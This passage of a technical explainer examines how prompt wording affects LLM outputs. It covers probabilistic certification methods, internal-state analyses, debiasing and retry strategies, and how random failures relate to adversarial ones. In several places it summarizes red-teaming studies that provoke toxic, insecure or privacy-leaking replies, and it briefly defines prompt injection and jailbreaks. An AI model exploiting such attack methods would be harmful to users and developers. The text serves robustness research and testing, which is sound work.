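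A distribution guarantee does not cover prompts that the program never generates, and an attacker can choose one of those. A prompt with a low success rate can also go unnoticed within the distribution. For the four ticket prompts from earlier, more samples would narrow the interval around their average success rate of 0.79 without revealing that one prompt's rate is 0.40.

### Guarantees for all outputs of one prompt

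To find a wording's success rate, the company could sample many replies to it. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it can instead add up the probabilities of acceptable replies. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, present a program that does this without having to explore every possible output. It keeps a list of complete and partial outputs, each with its probability under the prompt, and works as follows:

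1. Begin with the empty output, which has probability 1. The lower bound on the success rate is 0 and the upper bound is 1.
2. Take the most probable output on the list that is still unresolved.
3. If it is partial, run the model once and replace it with all its one-token continuations. The probability of each is the probability of the partial output times that of the new token. The bounds stay the same.
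4. If it is complete, check it against the specification. If it passes, add its probability to the lower bound. If it fails, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every unresolved output has a probability no higher than a chosen tolerance ε, or until the computing budget runs out.

The true success rate always lies between the bounds, because the unresolved outputs could all pass or all fail. In a small example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a model has to write a command that lists the files in a folder. The specification forbids `rm`, which deletes files, and two other strings. With ε = 0.08, four complete outputs change the bounds:

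| Complete output | Probability | Passes? | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -la` | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| `ls` | 0.18 | yes | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | yes | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | no | 0.58 | 0.91 |

After eight runs of the model, the bounds on the success rate are 0.58 and 0.91. The 0.33 between them is the total probability of outputs that are each too improbable to explore at this tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial output per run can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs. Because a vocabulary may contain 150,000 tokens, in practice the program discards the least probable continuations and counts their probability towards the upper bound, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them wider.

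The specification can be any deterministic check that uses only the finished reply, such as a JSON parser or a comparison with a ticket's known label. Chaudhary and colleagues describe a stricter condition, that if a partial output violates the specification, every continuation must violate it too. "Contains no customer's name" meets this condition, but "valid JSON" does not, because `{"urgency"` is invalid on its own but can be continued into valid JSON. The revised text by Wadhwa and colleagues requires the condition only for a shortcut that stops exploring an output at its first violation. In the file-listing example, the shortcut would lower the upper bound to 0.83.

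This method is easy to apply to the ticket prompt if the company also uses constrained decoding. Only three outputs are then possible, so the company can compute p(T3 | c) with a few runs of the model. In the earlier example, p(T3 | c) is 0.82 if "high" is correct.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. They called a prompt safe if the output met the specification with a probability of at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. For comparison, they drew random replies with the same computing budget and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. The table shows two of the models on two tasks, avoiding toxic text and avoiding insecure program code:

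| Model and task | Method | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, toxicity | BEAVER | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| | Random replies | 4 | 64 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, toxicity | BEAVER | 279 | 1 | 20 |
| | Random replies | 34 | 0 | 266 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, code | BEAVER | 97 | 57 | 146 |
| | Random replies | 95 | 29 | 176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, code | BEAVER | 155 | 25 | 120 |
| | Random replies | 130 | 21 | 149 |

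BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as random sampling on the toxicity task, but only 1.2 times as many on the code task. Every prompt included instructions designed to provoke bad output, so the high counts do not reflect ordinary use.

Many prompts remained undecided even though replies in these two tasks were limited to 32 tokens. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of undecided prompts from 176 to 99 but raised the average number of runs per prompt from about 220 to about 6,100. Certifying a 400-word blog post this way would be far from feasible, because almost every possible version of the post has a tiny probability.

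Models that write out their reasoning before they answer have a similar problem, because the reasoning can be long. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts and computed bounds only for the answer that followed. With one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some of the reasoning samples and safe after others, so a bound on the answer after one sample is not a bound for the prompt as a whole.

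Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same tree of partial outputs specifically for harmful ones. Their search favours probable outputs for which the model's activations resemble those for known harmful replies. The total probability of the harmful outputs it finds is a proven lower bound on the probability of harm. If the activations are a poor guide, the bound is still valid but may be close to zero. The method requires that a harmful output stay harmful whatever text follows it.

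This search can prove that very rare failures exist. In one test with Llama 3.2 3B, random sampling found no harmful reply, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of harm ran from 0 to 0.052. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. The true value could still be anywhere between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.052, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

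The search gives no proven upper bound on harm, so it can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 prompts per task, using their own implementation of the rival method. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER identified 47 risky prompts on the toxicity task and 18 on the code task, while the search identified 20 and 13. The comparison favours BEAVER because it requires each method to find failures with a total probability of more than 10 per cent. At a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would normally leave a harmful output with a probability of 10⁻⁷ unresolved.

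All bounds of this kind require the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not fully disclose. A provider could compute the bounds for its own models, but its customers would have to trust the result.

### Combining prompts and outputs

Chaudhary and colleagues called BEAVER from Lumos to compute bounds for randomly drawn prompts. They wrote ten programs, each combining one request for an email address with random instructions meant to make the model reveal private data. Each program drew 50 prompts, and for each prompt BEAVER computed a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the reply would contain no private address.

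The Clopper–Pearson method works only for pass-or-fail results, and these results are numbers between 0 and 1. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore used the empirical Bernstein method, which adds a margin around the average based on how much the numbers vary. They split the 5 per cent error allowance equally between the lower and upper bounds. Averaged over the ten programs, the interval for Qwen3-4B was 0.52 to 0.76, which puts the average probability of revealing an address at 24 per cent or more. For Llama 3.2 3B, the interval was 0.39 to 0.90.

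When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one reply per prompt, the Clopper–Pearson interval was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models. The two methods would have been estimating the same average if the replies had come from the distribution that BEAVER analysed. However, they explain that the sampled replies depended on the models' default decoding settings. Such settings often make improbable tokens rarer or exclude them, whereas BEAVER's bounds apply to the unmodified probabilities. The company would need bounds for the settings it uses.

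Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two guarantees differently. They count how many of 300 random prompts BEAVER shows to be risky and apply the Clopper–Pearson method to that count. For Llama-3.3-70B on the code task, the count was 155, so with 95 per cent confidence, at least 46 per cent of the prompts in the distribution lead to insecure code more than 10 per cent of the time. The interval's upper end, 57 per cent, is not an upper bound on the share of risky prompts, because some of the prompts BEAVER could not classify may also be risky.

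For type preservation, the company would count safe prompts instead. Suppose it draws 50 prompts at random and BEAVER shows that each has a success rate of at least 0.9. The company can then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 93 per cent of the prompts in the distribution meet that threshold. This is more informative than a bound on the average, because it limits how common bad prompts can be.

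If the neighbourhood is a short list, the company can check every prompt on it. The smallest of the lower bounds is then a lower bound on worst-case robustness, with no statistical uncertainty. Twenty wordings and 1,000 labelled tickets make 20,000 prompts. BEAVER took 4 to 5 seconds per prompt on the toxicity and code tasks when it processed 32 at once, so checking all 20,000 at that speed would take about a day. The result would cover only those wordings and tickets, so a new ticket could still get the wrong label.

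### Mistaken checks and rare failures

A certificate can be wrong if the check that decides whether an output passes makes mistakes. Suppose 90 per cent of replies are correct, and a judge model accepts all of these but also a fifth of the wrong ones. It then passes 92 per cent of replies. Taking more samples narrows the interval around 92 per cent until it excludes the true rate of 90 per cent. If the company compares replies with labels assigned by its staff, mistakes in those labels also carry over into the certificate.

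Wadhwa and colleagues tested how much their toxicity results depended on the classifier's threshold. Moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the number of risky prompts for Gemma-3-12B only from 251 to 242, out of 318. The exact threshold therefore mattered little, but the classifier may still misjudge which text is toxic. A pass can also be misleading, as it was in their experiment with reasoning models. When a model drafted code in its reasoning and the draft passed the security check, the final answer was still risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for another. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed because it stopped before the insecure line.

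Even a correct certificate may allow more failures than the company can accept. If the company handles 10,000 tickets a day, a guaranteed success rate of 99 per cent allows an average of 100 wrong labels a day. The company would need 2,995 passes without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is at least 99.9 per cent, and about 3 million to show that it is at least 99.9999 per cent.

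## Why small changes matter and what reduces their effect

A language model computes its reply from the exact tokens in the prompt, so even a harmless edit changes the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Usually the effect is too small to notice, but sometimes it leads the model to produce a different token, and the rest of the reply builds on that token.

### From a changed token to a different reply

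The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Researchers call the vectors between layers hidden states. The final hidden state at the last position determines a score for every token in the vocabulary. Adding s to one token's score multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by eˢ.

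Suppose the company's ticket prompt asks for a short reason before the urgency label. Two words are almost equally likely to begin the reason, and a greeting at the start of the prompt raises the score of "Login" by 0.1:

| First word of the reason | Probability, original prompt | Probability, with greeting | Chance that the label is then "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
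| Login | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

With greedy decoding, the reason now begins with "Login" instead of "Nobody". A reason such as "Login problem reported" suggests an ordinary fault, so the most probable label changes from "high" to "medium". With random sampling, the greeting lowers the overall chance of "high" by only about 1 percentage point.

The greeting mattered because the two words were nearly tied. Their scores differed by ln(0.41/0.39) ≈ 0.05, less than the change of 0.1. If "Nobody" had a probability of 0.90 and "Login" 0.05, the gap would be ln(18) ≈ 2.9, and the greeting would not affect the greedy choice.

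Long replies contain many positions where the top tokens can be nearly tied. If a rewording changes the greedy choice at 1 per cent of positions, independently, a 200-token reply stays identical with probability 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent. Many of these changes are harmless in a blog post, where one word can replace another, but fewer are harmless in a strict format. For example, a single word before the opening brace makes the whole reply invalid JSON.

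### What happens inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, relate the change in a token's probability to the change in a hidden state. Let h be a hidden state under one prompt, Δh the difference when the wording changes, and g the gradient, which gives the rate at which the token's log probability changes with each number in h. For small Δh:

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖, approximately

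They measured both factors in 11 models of up to about 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for the same multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, ‖Δh‖ grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still tended to rise. An image classifier they trained for comparison instead brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers.

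This evidence is weaker than it looks. The formula is an approximation for small differences, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because the classifier's vectors were scaled to length 1, which limits the distance between any two of them to 2. The distances in the language model may have grown partly because its hidden state vectors became longer.

A high upper bound also does not mean that the probability changes much. If g is (1, 0) and Δh is (0, 5), the bound is 5 but the first-order change is 0, because Δh is perpendicular to g. If Δh is (5, 0), the first-order change is 5. Liu and Chu found that models with higher average bounds were more sensitive to wording than others in the same series, but this is a correlation across a few models that also differ in size.

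They also forced Δh to 0 at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity. Some reduction is expected, since two runs with identical internal states would produce identical outputs from then on.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested the role of direction in larger models. They took 500 multiple-choice questions with six rewrites each. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in their original form. Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8.1 per cent) and Gemma 4 31B on 185 of 2,568 (7.2 per cent).

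Near ties predicted many of these failures. Hu and colleagues ranked the rewrites by the gap between the scores of the correct option and its closest rival on the original question. A randomly chosen failure had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen success 87 per cent of the time for Qwen and 79 per cent for Gemma. Adding the size of the internal shift and its growth across a few layers raised these figures to 95 and 91 per cent. These results are correlations, and the researchers used the same data to choose the layers. When they applied the Qwen formula to another set of questions, it ranked failures slightly less well than the gap alone.

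Hu and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on 72 of Qwen's failures. They moved the last token's hidden state at layer 54 of 64 halfway back towards its value for the original question, which corrected 51 per cent of the answers. Random moves of the same size corrected fewer than 3 per cent, so the answer depends on the shift's direction as well as its size. Fully restoring the hidden state corrected only 81 per cent of a larger set of 187 failures, probably because the other tokens still carried the effects of the rewrite.

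The useful direction differed between questions, so subtracting one fixed "rewording" vector would not work for all of them. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues put the answer options in four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so under only one order and none under all four. The correction also needs the hidden state from the original prompt, which is not available when a user sends only the reworded one.

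In a preliminary check by an AI system, three of the six kinds of rewrite did not pass a strict test of whether the task was still the same. Among the rewrites that passed, the failure rate was similar, at 19 of 221 (8.6 per cent), so faulty rewrites do not account for the main result.

Different edits also disturb a model in different ways. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made six kinds of change to 300 Wikipedia passages and compared the models' outputs, hidden states and attention heads. They tested outputs in four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2. "Surprise" is the average negative log probability of the text's tokens, which was 3.9 for unchanged passages.

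| Change | Difference in output, 5% changed | Difference in output, 30% changed | Surprise, 30% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54% | 88% | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 51% | 80% | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 18% | 58% | 8.6 |
| Random words | 21% | 57% | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 13% | 42% | 5.4 |
| Shuffled tokens | 11% | 39% | 6.0 |

The first two rows cannot be compared directly with the others. Changing 5 per cent of characters alters about 23 per cent of five-letter words, and one wrong letter can make the tokenizer split a word differently. Random tokens produced the most surprise, probably in part because a random token is itself hard to predict. None of these measures shows whether the output still met a specification.

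Chan and colleagues also ran the smallest GPT-2 on a damaged passage, replaced one attention head's output with its output on the clean passage, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Repairs tended to be larger for heads that make the tokens they attend to more probable (rank correlations of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling). The link with copying is a correlation, even though each replacement was an intervention. Heads with a large influence on the output may repair more, whatever their function.

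### Subtracting the average shift

If changed prompts push a score in a consistent direction, one can measure the push and subtract it. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call this debiasing. Let Mᵢ(x) be the score for label i given an internal input x, and δ a random change to x. The expected shift is:

E[Mᵢ(x + δ) − Mᵢ(x)]

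The corrected score is Mᵢ(x) − bᵢ, where bᵢ is a constant chosen to offset the shift. Suppose a model labels a ticket urgent if its score is above 0. Ticket A isn't urgent and scores −2, while ticket B is urgent and scores 2:

- **Both scores rise by 3.** They become 1 and 5, so A gets the wrong label. Subtracting 1.5 gives −0.5 and 3.5, and both labels are correct.
- **The scores move towards each other.** They become −0.5 and 0.5. No constant can move both away from 0, so debiasing does not help.
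- **The scores move apart.** They become −4 and 4, and there is nothing to correct.

In the first case, subtracting 1.5 also lowers the original scores to −3.5 and 0.5, which leaves B only just above the threshold. Subtracting the full shift of 3 would leave B at −1, with the wrong label under the original prompt.

A constant bᵢ subtracts the same amount from every prompt. Zhou and colleagues also let bᵢ depend on the hidden state, so that it can subtract more from changed prompts than from original ones. They fit a linear formula for the shift by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and has an exact solution, so it needs no iterative training. The fit uses pairs of original and changed prompts but doesn't need the correct labels.

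They tested this version on classification tasks in which the first token of the reply gives the label. "Format" changes alter the template's layout, while "text" changes include typos and invisible characters. All figures are averages, relative to the model's original accuracy or to the loss:

| Change | Model | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered | Effect on accuracy with original prompts |
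|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Format | Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Format | Qwen3-8B | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Text | Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Text | Olmo-3-7B | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Text | Qwen3-8B | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

For Llama with format changes, the share of lost accuracy that debiasing recovered had a standard deviation of 97 percentage points between tasks, so debiasing almost certainly lowered accuracy on some tasks. The losses from prompt changes are larger than usual because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1 per cent. For a company whose tickets rarely contain typos, Llama's loss of 16 per cent on original prompts would outweigh the benefit of debiasing.

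Debiasing can also make it easier to certify a label. Let ρ be the lead of the correct label over its closest rival under the original prompt, μ the expected reduction in that lead when the prompt changes, and V the variance of the reduction. In simplified form, the label stays correct for at least a fraction 1 − φ of random changes if:

ρ > μ + √(V/φ)

This follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. With V = 1 and φ = 0.1, the square root is about 3.2. A lead of 5 is enough if μ is 1 but too small if μ is 3, so reducing the expected shift can turn an uncertified prompt into a certified one.

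With φ = 0.1 and format changes, the share of test examples with a certificate rose from 9 to 56 per cent for Qwen and from 8 to 17 per cent for Llama. In practice, certified examples stayed correct under nearly all changes. The guarantee covers random changes from the distribution that Zhou and colleagues assume. Calculating it generally requires the correct label, which the company doesn't have for a new ticket.

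Once fitted, the correction adds almost no computation to a reply, but it requires access to the model's weights. The evidence for free text is preliminary. On school maths problems, text changes lowered Qwen's accuracy by 34 percentage points. Correcting the hidden states at layer 8 recovered 69 per cent of this loss, but correcting them at layer 32 increased the loss by 80 per cent.

### Changing the training or the layers

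Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 52 tasks by Seleznyov and colleagues (2025) in which fine-tuning a model on many versions of each prompt did not consistently improve robustness. This may be because random versions include few of the wordings that cause failures.

Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, a method by Fu and Barez (2025), searches for harmful changes during training. It makes the changes to hidden states instead of words and alternates between two loops:

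1. The inner loop keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts a change to the hidden states so that the model does worse. A penalty keeps the change close enough to count as a paraphrase.
2. The outer loop keeps that change fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives a good answer despite it.

Fu and Barez measured how often a judge preferred a model's answer to a reference model's, using the paraphrase of each request on which the model did worst. Their method raised this rate by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The inner loop adds computation during training but not when the model replies. A changed hidden state may not correspond to any real sentence. If the penalty is too weak, the model may also learn to ignore differences that should change its answer.

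*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) argues that training should focus on the parts of an output that change most. A summary may keep nearly all its wording but get a name or number wrong, and an average over the whole text can hide that error. The method splits the outputs for the original and changed prompts into segments at punctuation marks, matches segments with similar hidden states, and calculates how far each has drifted. The training penalty combines the average drift with a term that gives most weight to the segments that drifted most. A second penalty limits how far fine-tuning can move the attention weights.

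The results compare whole summaries, so they do not show which segments break. For the small model BART-base on news articles, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, dropped by an average of 0.12 per cent, compared with 0.64 per cent for an earlier method, SMART. In the lower average, gains under some prompt changes apparently cancel losses under others. Averaging the size of each change in score, whether gain or loss, gives about 0.26 per cent, which is still below SMART's 0.64 per cent.

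On medical articles, another small model's summaries stayed much closer in meaning to its original summaries than they did with SMART, but typos reduced their ROUGE-L by 32 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for SMART. Li and colleagues suggest that such drops may partly reflect acceptable rewording. Even so, keeping outputs stable clearly doesn't guarantee that they agree with a good answer. Training also has to process both versions of every prompt.

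Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, instead change the feed-forward networks. A function f is monotone if increasing its inputs never decreases its outputs:

if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

A network is monotone (raising an input never lowers the output) if all its weights are at least 0 and its activation function never decreases. For example, 2a + 3b is monotone in a and b, but 2a − 3b isn't, because raising b lowers the result and can cancel the effect of raising a. To keep a weight positive, Cooper and colleagues compute it as log(1 + eᵛ) and train v, which can take any value. They leave attention unrestricted, so the model can still represent words such as "not".

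They tested monotone layers on T5-small, a summarization model with 60 million parameters. An attack called HotFlip used gradients to replace up to five tokens in each of 100 articles, and counted as successful if the model's loss rose by more than 10 per cent. The success rate was 19 per cent with monotone layers and 63 per cent with ordinary layers and the same fine-tuning. ROUGE-L on unchanged articles was 24.2 with monotone layers and 25.0 without them.

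A monotone function can be very sensitive. For example, 100x is monotone but magnifies every change a hundredfold. Cooper and colleagues explain the result by showing that monotone layers can weaken the gradients that HotFlip follows. HotFlip may therefore have missed harmful replacements, and a search that doesn't use gradients would help test this. The experiment also did not include paraphrases or a large model.

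### Revising the prompt automatically

A company without access to a model's weights can still change its own instructions. A program can automate the work:

1. Run the current prompt on a set of labelled tickets and collect the failures.
2. Give the failures to a language model and ask it to revise the instructions.
3. Run the revised prompt on the tickets and keep it if more replies pass.
4. Repeat until the pass rate stops rising.
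5. Measure the final prompt on fresh tickets.

Instructions can make a large difference when the original prompt leaves something out, as Spiess and colleagues found when they manually added an instruction and an example about errors. Automatic revision searches for such improvements without a person diagnosing each failure.

The fresh tickets are needed because the best of several measured rates tends to be too high by chance, and the worst too low.

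A revised prompt can also have a higher success rate without being more stable. The search improves p(c) for one wording, and the model may still fail when a ticket contains a typo or an irrelevant sentence. To improve worst-case robustness, the program would have to test each revision on several versions of every ticket and keep the revision whose worst result is best. This multiplies the number of model calls, although most of them are a one-time expense for the company. Someone should check that the revised prompt still sets the same task, because a program can raise the pass rate by dropping a requirement that the tests do not cover.

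### Sampling again until a reply passes

If a program can check the specification, the company can reject a bad reply and sample another. With a success probability of p and independent attempts, the chance that at least one of k replies passes is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.6 and three attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94. If the program stops at the first success, it makes 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 model calls per ticket on average.

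Retrying also narrows the gap between wordings. The four ticket prompts produced T2, a JSON object with an allowed label, between 40 and 95 per cent of the time. With three attempts, the worst wording succeeds 78 per cent of the time and the best more than 99.9 per cent. Constrained decoding can guarantee T2 without retries, but retrying also works for requirements that are easier to check afterwards than to enforce during generation, such as whether a program passes its tests.

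The formula overestimates success when errors repeat on the same tickets. Suppose the model always succeeds on 60 per cent of tickets and always fails on the rest. The average success rate is 0.6, but at least one of three attempts succeeds on only 60 per cent of tickets. In a less extreme case, the success rate p is 0.9 for half of the tickets and 0.3 for the other half. At least one of three attempts then succeeds on 83 per cent of tickets, less than the 94 per cent the formula gives for the average p of 0.6.

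In practice, errors seem to repeat on the same prompts. Dong and colleagues sampled ten answers to each original prompt, and all ten passed far more often than they would have if every prompt had the same success rate. The failures must therefore be concentrated in a minority of prompts, where another attempt is less likely to help. Greedy decoding is the extreme case because it normally produces the same answer again. A retry can instead use random sampling, reword the prompt or include an error message from the checker.

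T3 requires the correct label, and the company has no exact checker for this. Suppose 60 per cent of labels are correct, and a judge model accepts all of these and a fifth of the wrong ones. Of every 100 replies, it accepts 60 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so about 88 per cent of accepted replies are correct. Further attempts raise the chance of getting an accepted reply, but the share of accepted replies that are correct stays the same.

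A majority vote needs no judge, but it improves accuracy much less. If the model chooses between two labels and picks the correct one 60 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent replies is correct 65 per cent of the time. If it picks the wrong label more often than not, more votes make the result worse.

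## The relation to adversarial robustness

Researchers who study ordinary prompt changes and those who study attacks both ask whether a model's output stays in a type T over a neighbourhood B of contexts. The company with the support tickets has to handle both kinds of change. One customer may mistype a word, and another may write a ticket designed to get a trivial complaint labelled "high". The two problems differ in who chooses the change, whether it must preserve the task, and what the specification requires.

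| Situation | Who chooses the change | Must it preserve the task? | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | Nobody chooses it for its effect on the model | Yes | Task success, such as the correct label |
| Attack on accuracy | An attacker | Yes | Task success |
| Prompt injection | The author of a text that the model should only read | No | The program takes no action that only this text requests |
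| Jailbreak | The user | No | The output contains nothing that the developer forbids |

Average-case robustness matters more for ordinary variation, and worst-case robustness matters more for attacks.

An attack on accuracy has to leave the correct answer unchanged, because otherwise the model's new reply may be right. A safety specification often forbids the same outputs in every context, so an attacker can rewrite the whole request without changing T. The neighbourhood then includes everything the attacker can write. But some safety rules depend on the context. For example, a rule might allow a program to reveal an address only to the customer who lives there.

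A model that refuses every request meets most safety specifications but is useless, like the model that answers "low" to every ticket. Safety testing therefore also needs to measure task success.

### From random failures to the worst case

Suppose each random variant of a prompt fails with probability 1 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that 100 variants contain at least one failure is:

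1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

With 500 variants, it is more than 99 per cent. But failures are rarely independent. In each row of this table, the average failure rate over all tickets and variants is 1 per cent:

| Pattern of failures | Chance that at least one of 100 variants fails for a random ticket |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent of tickets fail under every variant | 1% |
| 10 per cent of tickets fail under each variant with probability 10 per cent, and the rest never fail | 10% |
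| Every ticket fails under each variant with probability 1 per cent, independently | 63% |
| Every ticket fails under exactly one of the 100 variants | 100% |

Failures seem to cluster in practice, as GPT-5's did on IFEval++. The 63 per cent figure may therefore be too high for a random ticket and far too low for a fragile one.

The estimate also assumes that the variants are a random sample. Suppose the correct label's score is 1.95 above its closest rival's, and there are 20 harmless changes that each reduce this lead by 0.1. Only the version with all 20 changes gets the wrong label. If each change is independently present with probability one half, this version comes up about once in a million draws, so a sample of 100 has about a 0.01 per cent chance of including it. An attacker who knows how each change affects the score can choose that version immediately. Real changes don't add up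 so neatly, but even partial information about the model can make a search much more efficient than random testing.

A test that adds arbitrary irrelevant phrases to a prompt can miss most of the errors caused by phrases chosen for their effect on the model. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added phrases without content to the questions for a model that answers by selecting operations. The model's accuracy fell from 33.5 per cent to 3.3 per cent when the phrases were built from words that strongly influenced its choice of operation, but only to 27.1 per cent when they were built from words with little influence.

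A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none. To prove that, the company would need a certificate that covers the whole neighbourhood.

### Noise and nearby errors in images

For image classifiers, there is a mathematical link between random errors and adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberately chosen changes that cause a wrong answer. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a picture as a list of n numbers and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and μ is below one half, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is:

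d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a fraction μ of a standard normal distribution lies. For an error rate of 1 per cent among noisy copies, it is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original. A typical noisy copy is at a distance of σ√n, which is 5.54 for a small colour picture with 3,072 numbers, more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error.

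The gap is so large because random noise spreads over all 3,072 directions, and only the part pointing towards the boundary matters. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction, much as the attacker in the ticket example applies all 20 changes at once.

The boundaries of neural networks aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on several classifiers. For most pictures, the nearest error they could find was roughly at the predicted distance. They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. It implies that if μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. But this result applies to noisy pictures, so it doesn't prove that every clean picture has an error nearby.

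The argument links adversarial examples to a classifier's errors on noisy inputs, which may differ from its ordinary mistakes. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied a visual task with a known boundary between the classes. When training approximated unlimited data, most ordinary test errors were close to that boundary, on pictures that people also found harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Searching only among pictures that could occur in the task reduced the adversarial errors by 90 per cent, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

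The formula doesn't transfer directly to text, for several reasons:

- Gaussian noise changes every number in a picture by a small amount, whereas the smallest possible edit to a prompt adds, removes or replaces a whole token. One can add noise to the token vectors inside a model, but the nearest error may then be a set of vectors that no text produces.
- Ford and colleagues assume that noise leaves the correct label unchanged. Random changes to many words would destroy the ticket's message, and a single "not" can reverse it.
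- The formula relies on straight-line distance and on noise that is equally strong in every direction. Edit distance has neither property.

If a language model fails on random variants of a prompt, it may well also fail on variants close to the original, but only experiments on text can show how close those variants are.

### Which parts of a prompt are vulnerable

In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which part of a prompt an attacker could change to the most effect, using a method called ComPerturb. They used a language model to sort each sentence of a prompt into one of five parts: the model's role, the directive (the main instruction), additional information, the output format and examples. They then changed one part at a time by inserting special characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, rewriting sentences or deleting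 the whole part.

The experiment covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and four kinds of task: biomedical questions, translation, password strength and programming. The table uses averages from the 2025 preprint by Zheng and colleagues. The middle column shows the mean over the four kinds of change that leave the part in place.

| Part of the prompt | Failures after a change to the part | Failures after deletion of the part |
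|---|---|---|
| Directive | 60.3% | 84.7% |
| Additional information | 55.4% | 61.8% |
| Control group | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Output format | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Examples | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Role | 52.3% | 53.4% |

The directive was the most vulnerable part of the prompt, but changing it raised the failure rate by only about 6 percentage points. The rate was already 54.6 per cent in the control group, which Zheng and colleagues describe as prompts in which no meaningful part changed. Under the stated criteria, the failure rates include failures that would have happened anyway. For example, a translation that scores below 20 on a standard measure of quality counts as a successful attack, even if the original prompt would also have produced a translation scoring below 20.

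Changes to the output format, the examples and the role had lower average failure rates than the control group, although the paper claims that the control group had the lowest. The paper also claims that changes of meaning were more effective than changes of form, but the failure rates averaged over the five parts were almost the same: 54.6 per cent with special characters, 54.7 per cent with synonyms and 55.3 per cent with rewritten sentences.

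Deleting the directive had by far the largest effect, but a model can't be expected to complete a task it hasn't been given. The deletion changes the specification, so the effect isn't a failure of type preservation. The low figure for the output format is also of limited use to the company, because the test for the question-answering tasks checked whether the reply contained the correct answer. A correct answer in the wrong format could still pass.

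Zheng and colleagues also report results for the 20 per cent of changed prompts whose surprisal under a language model increased most from the original. They say this selection keeps the prompts plausible, but it favours the strangest text. Failure rates rose in this group, but they also rose by about 7 points in the control group.

### Irrelevant text that raises reasoning errors

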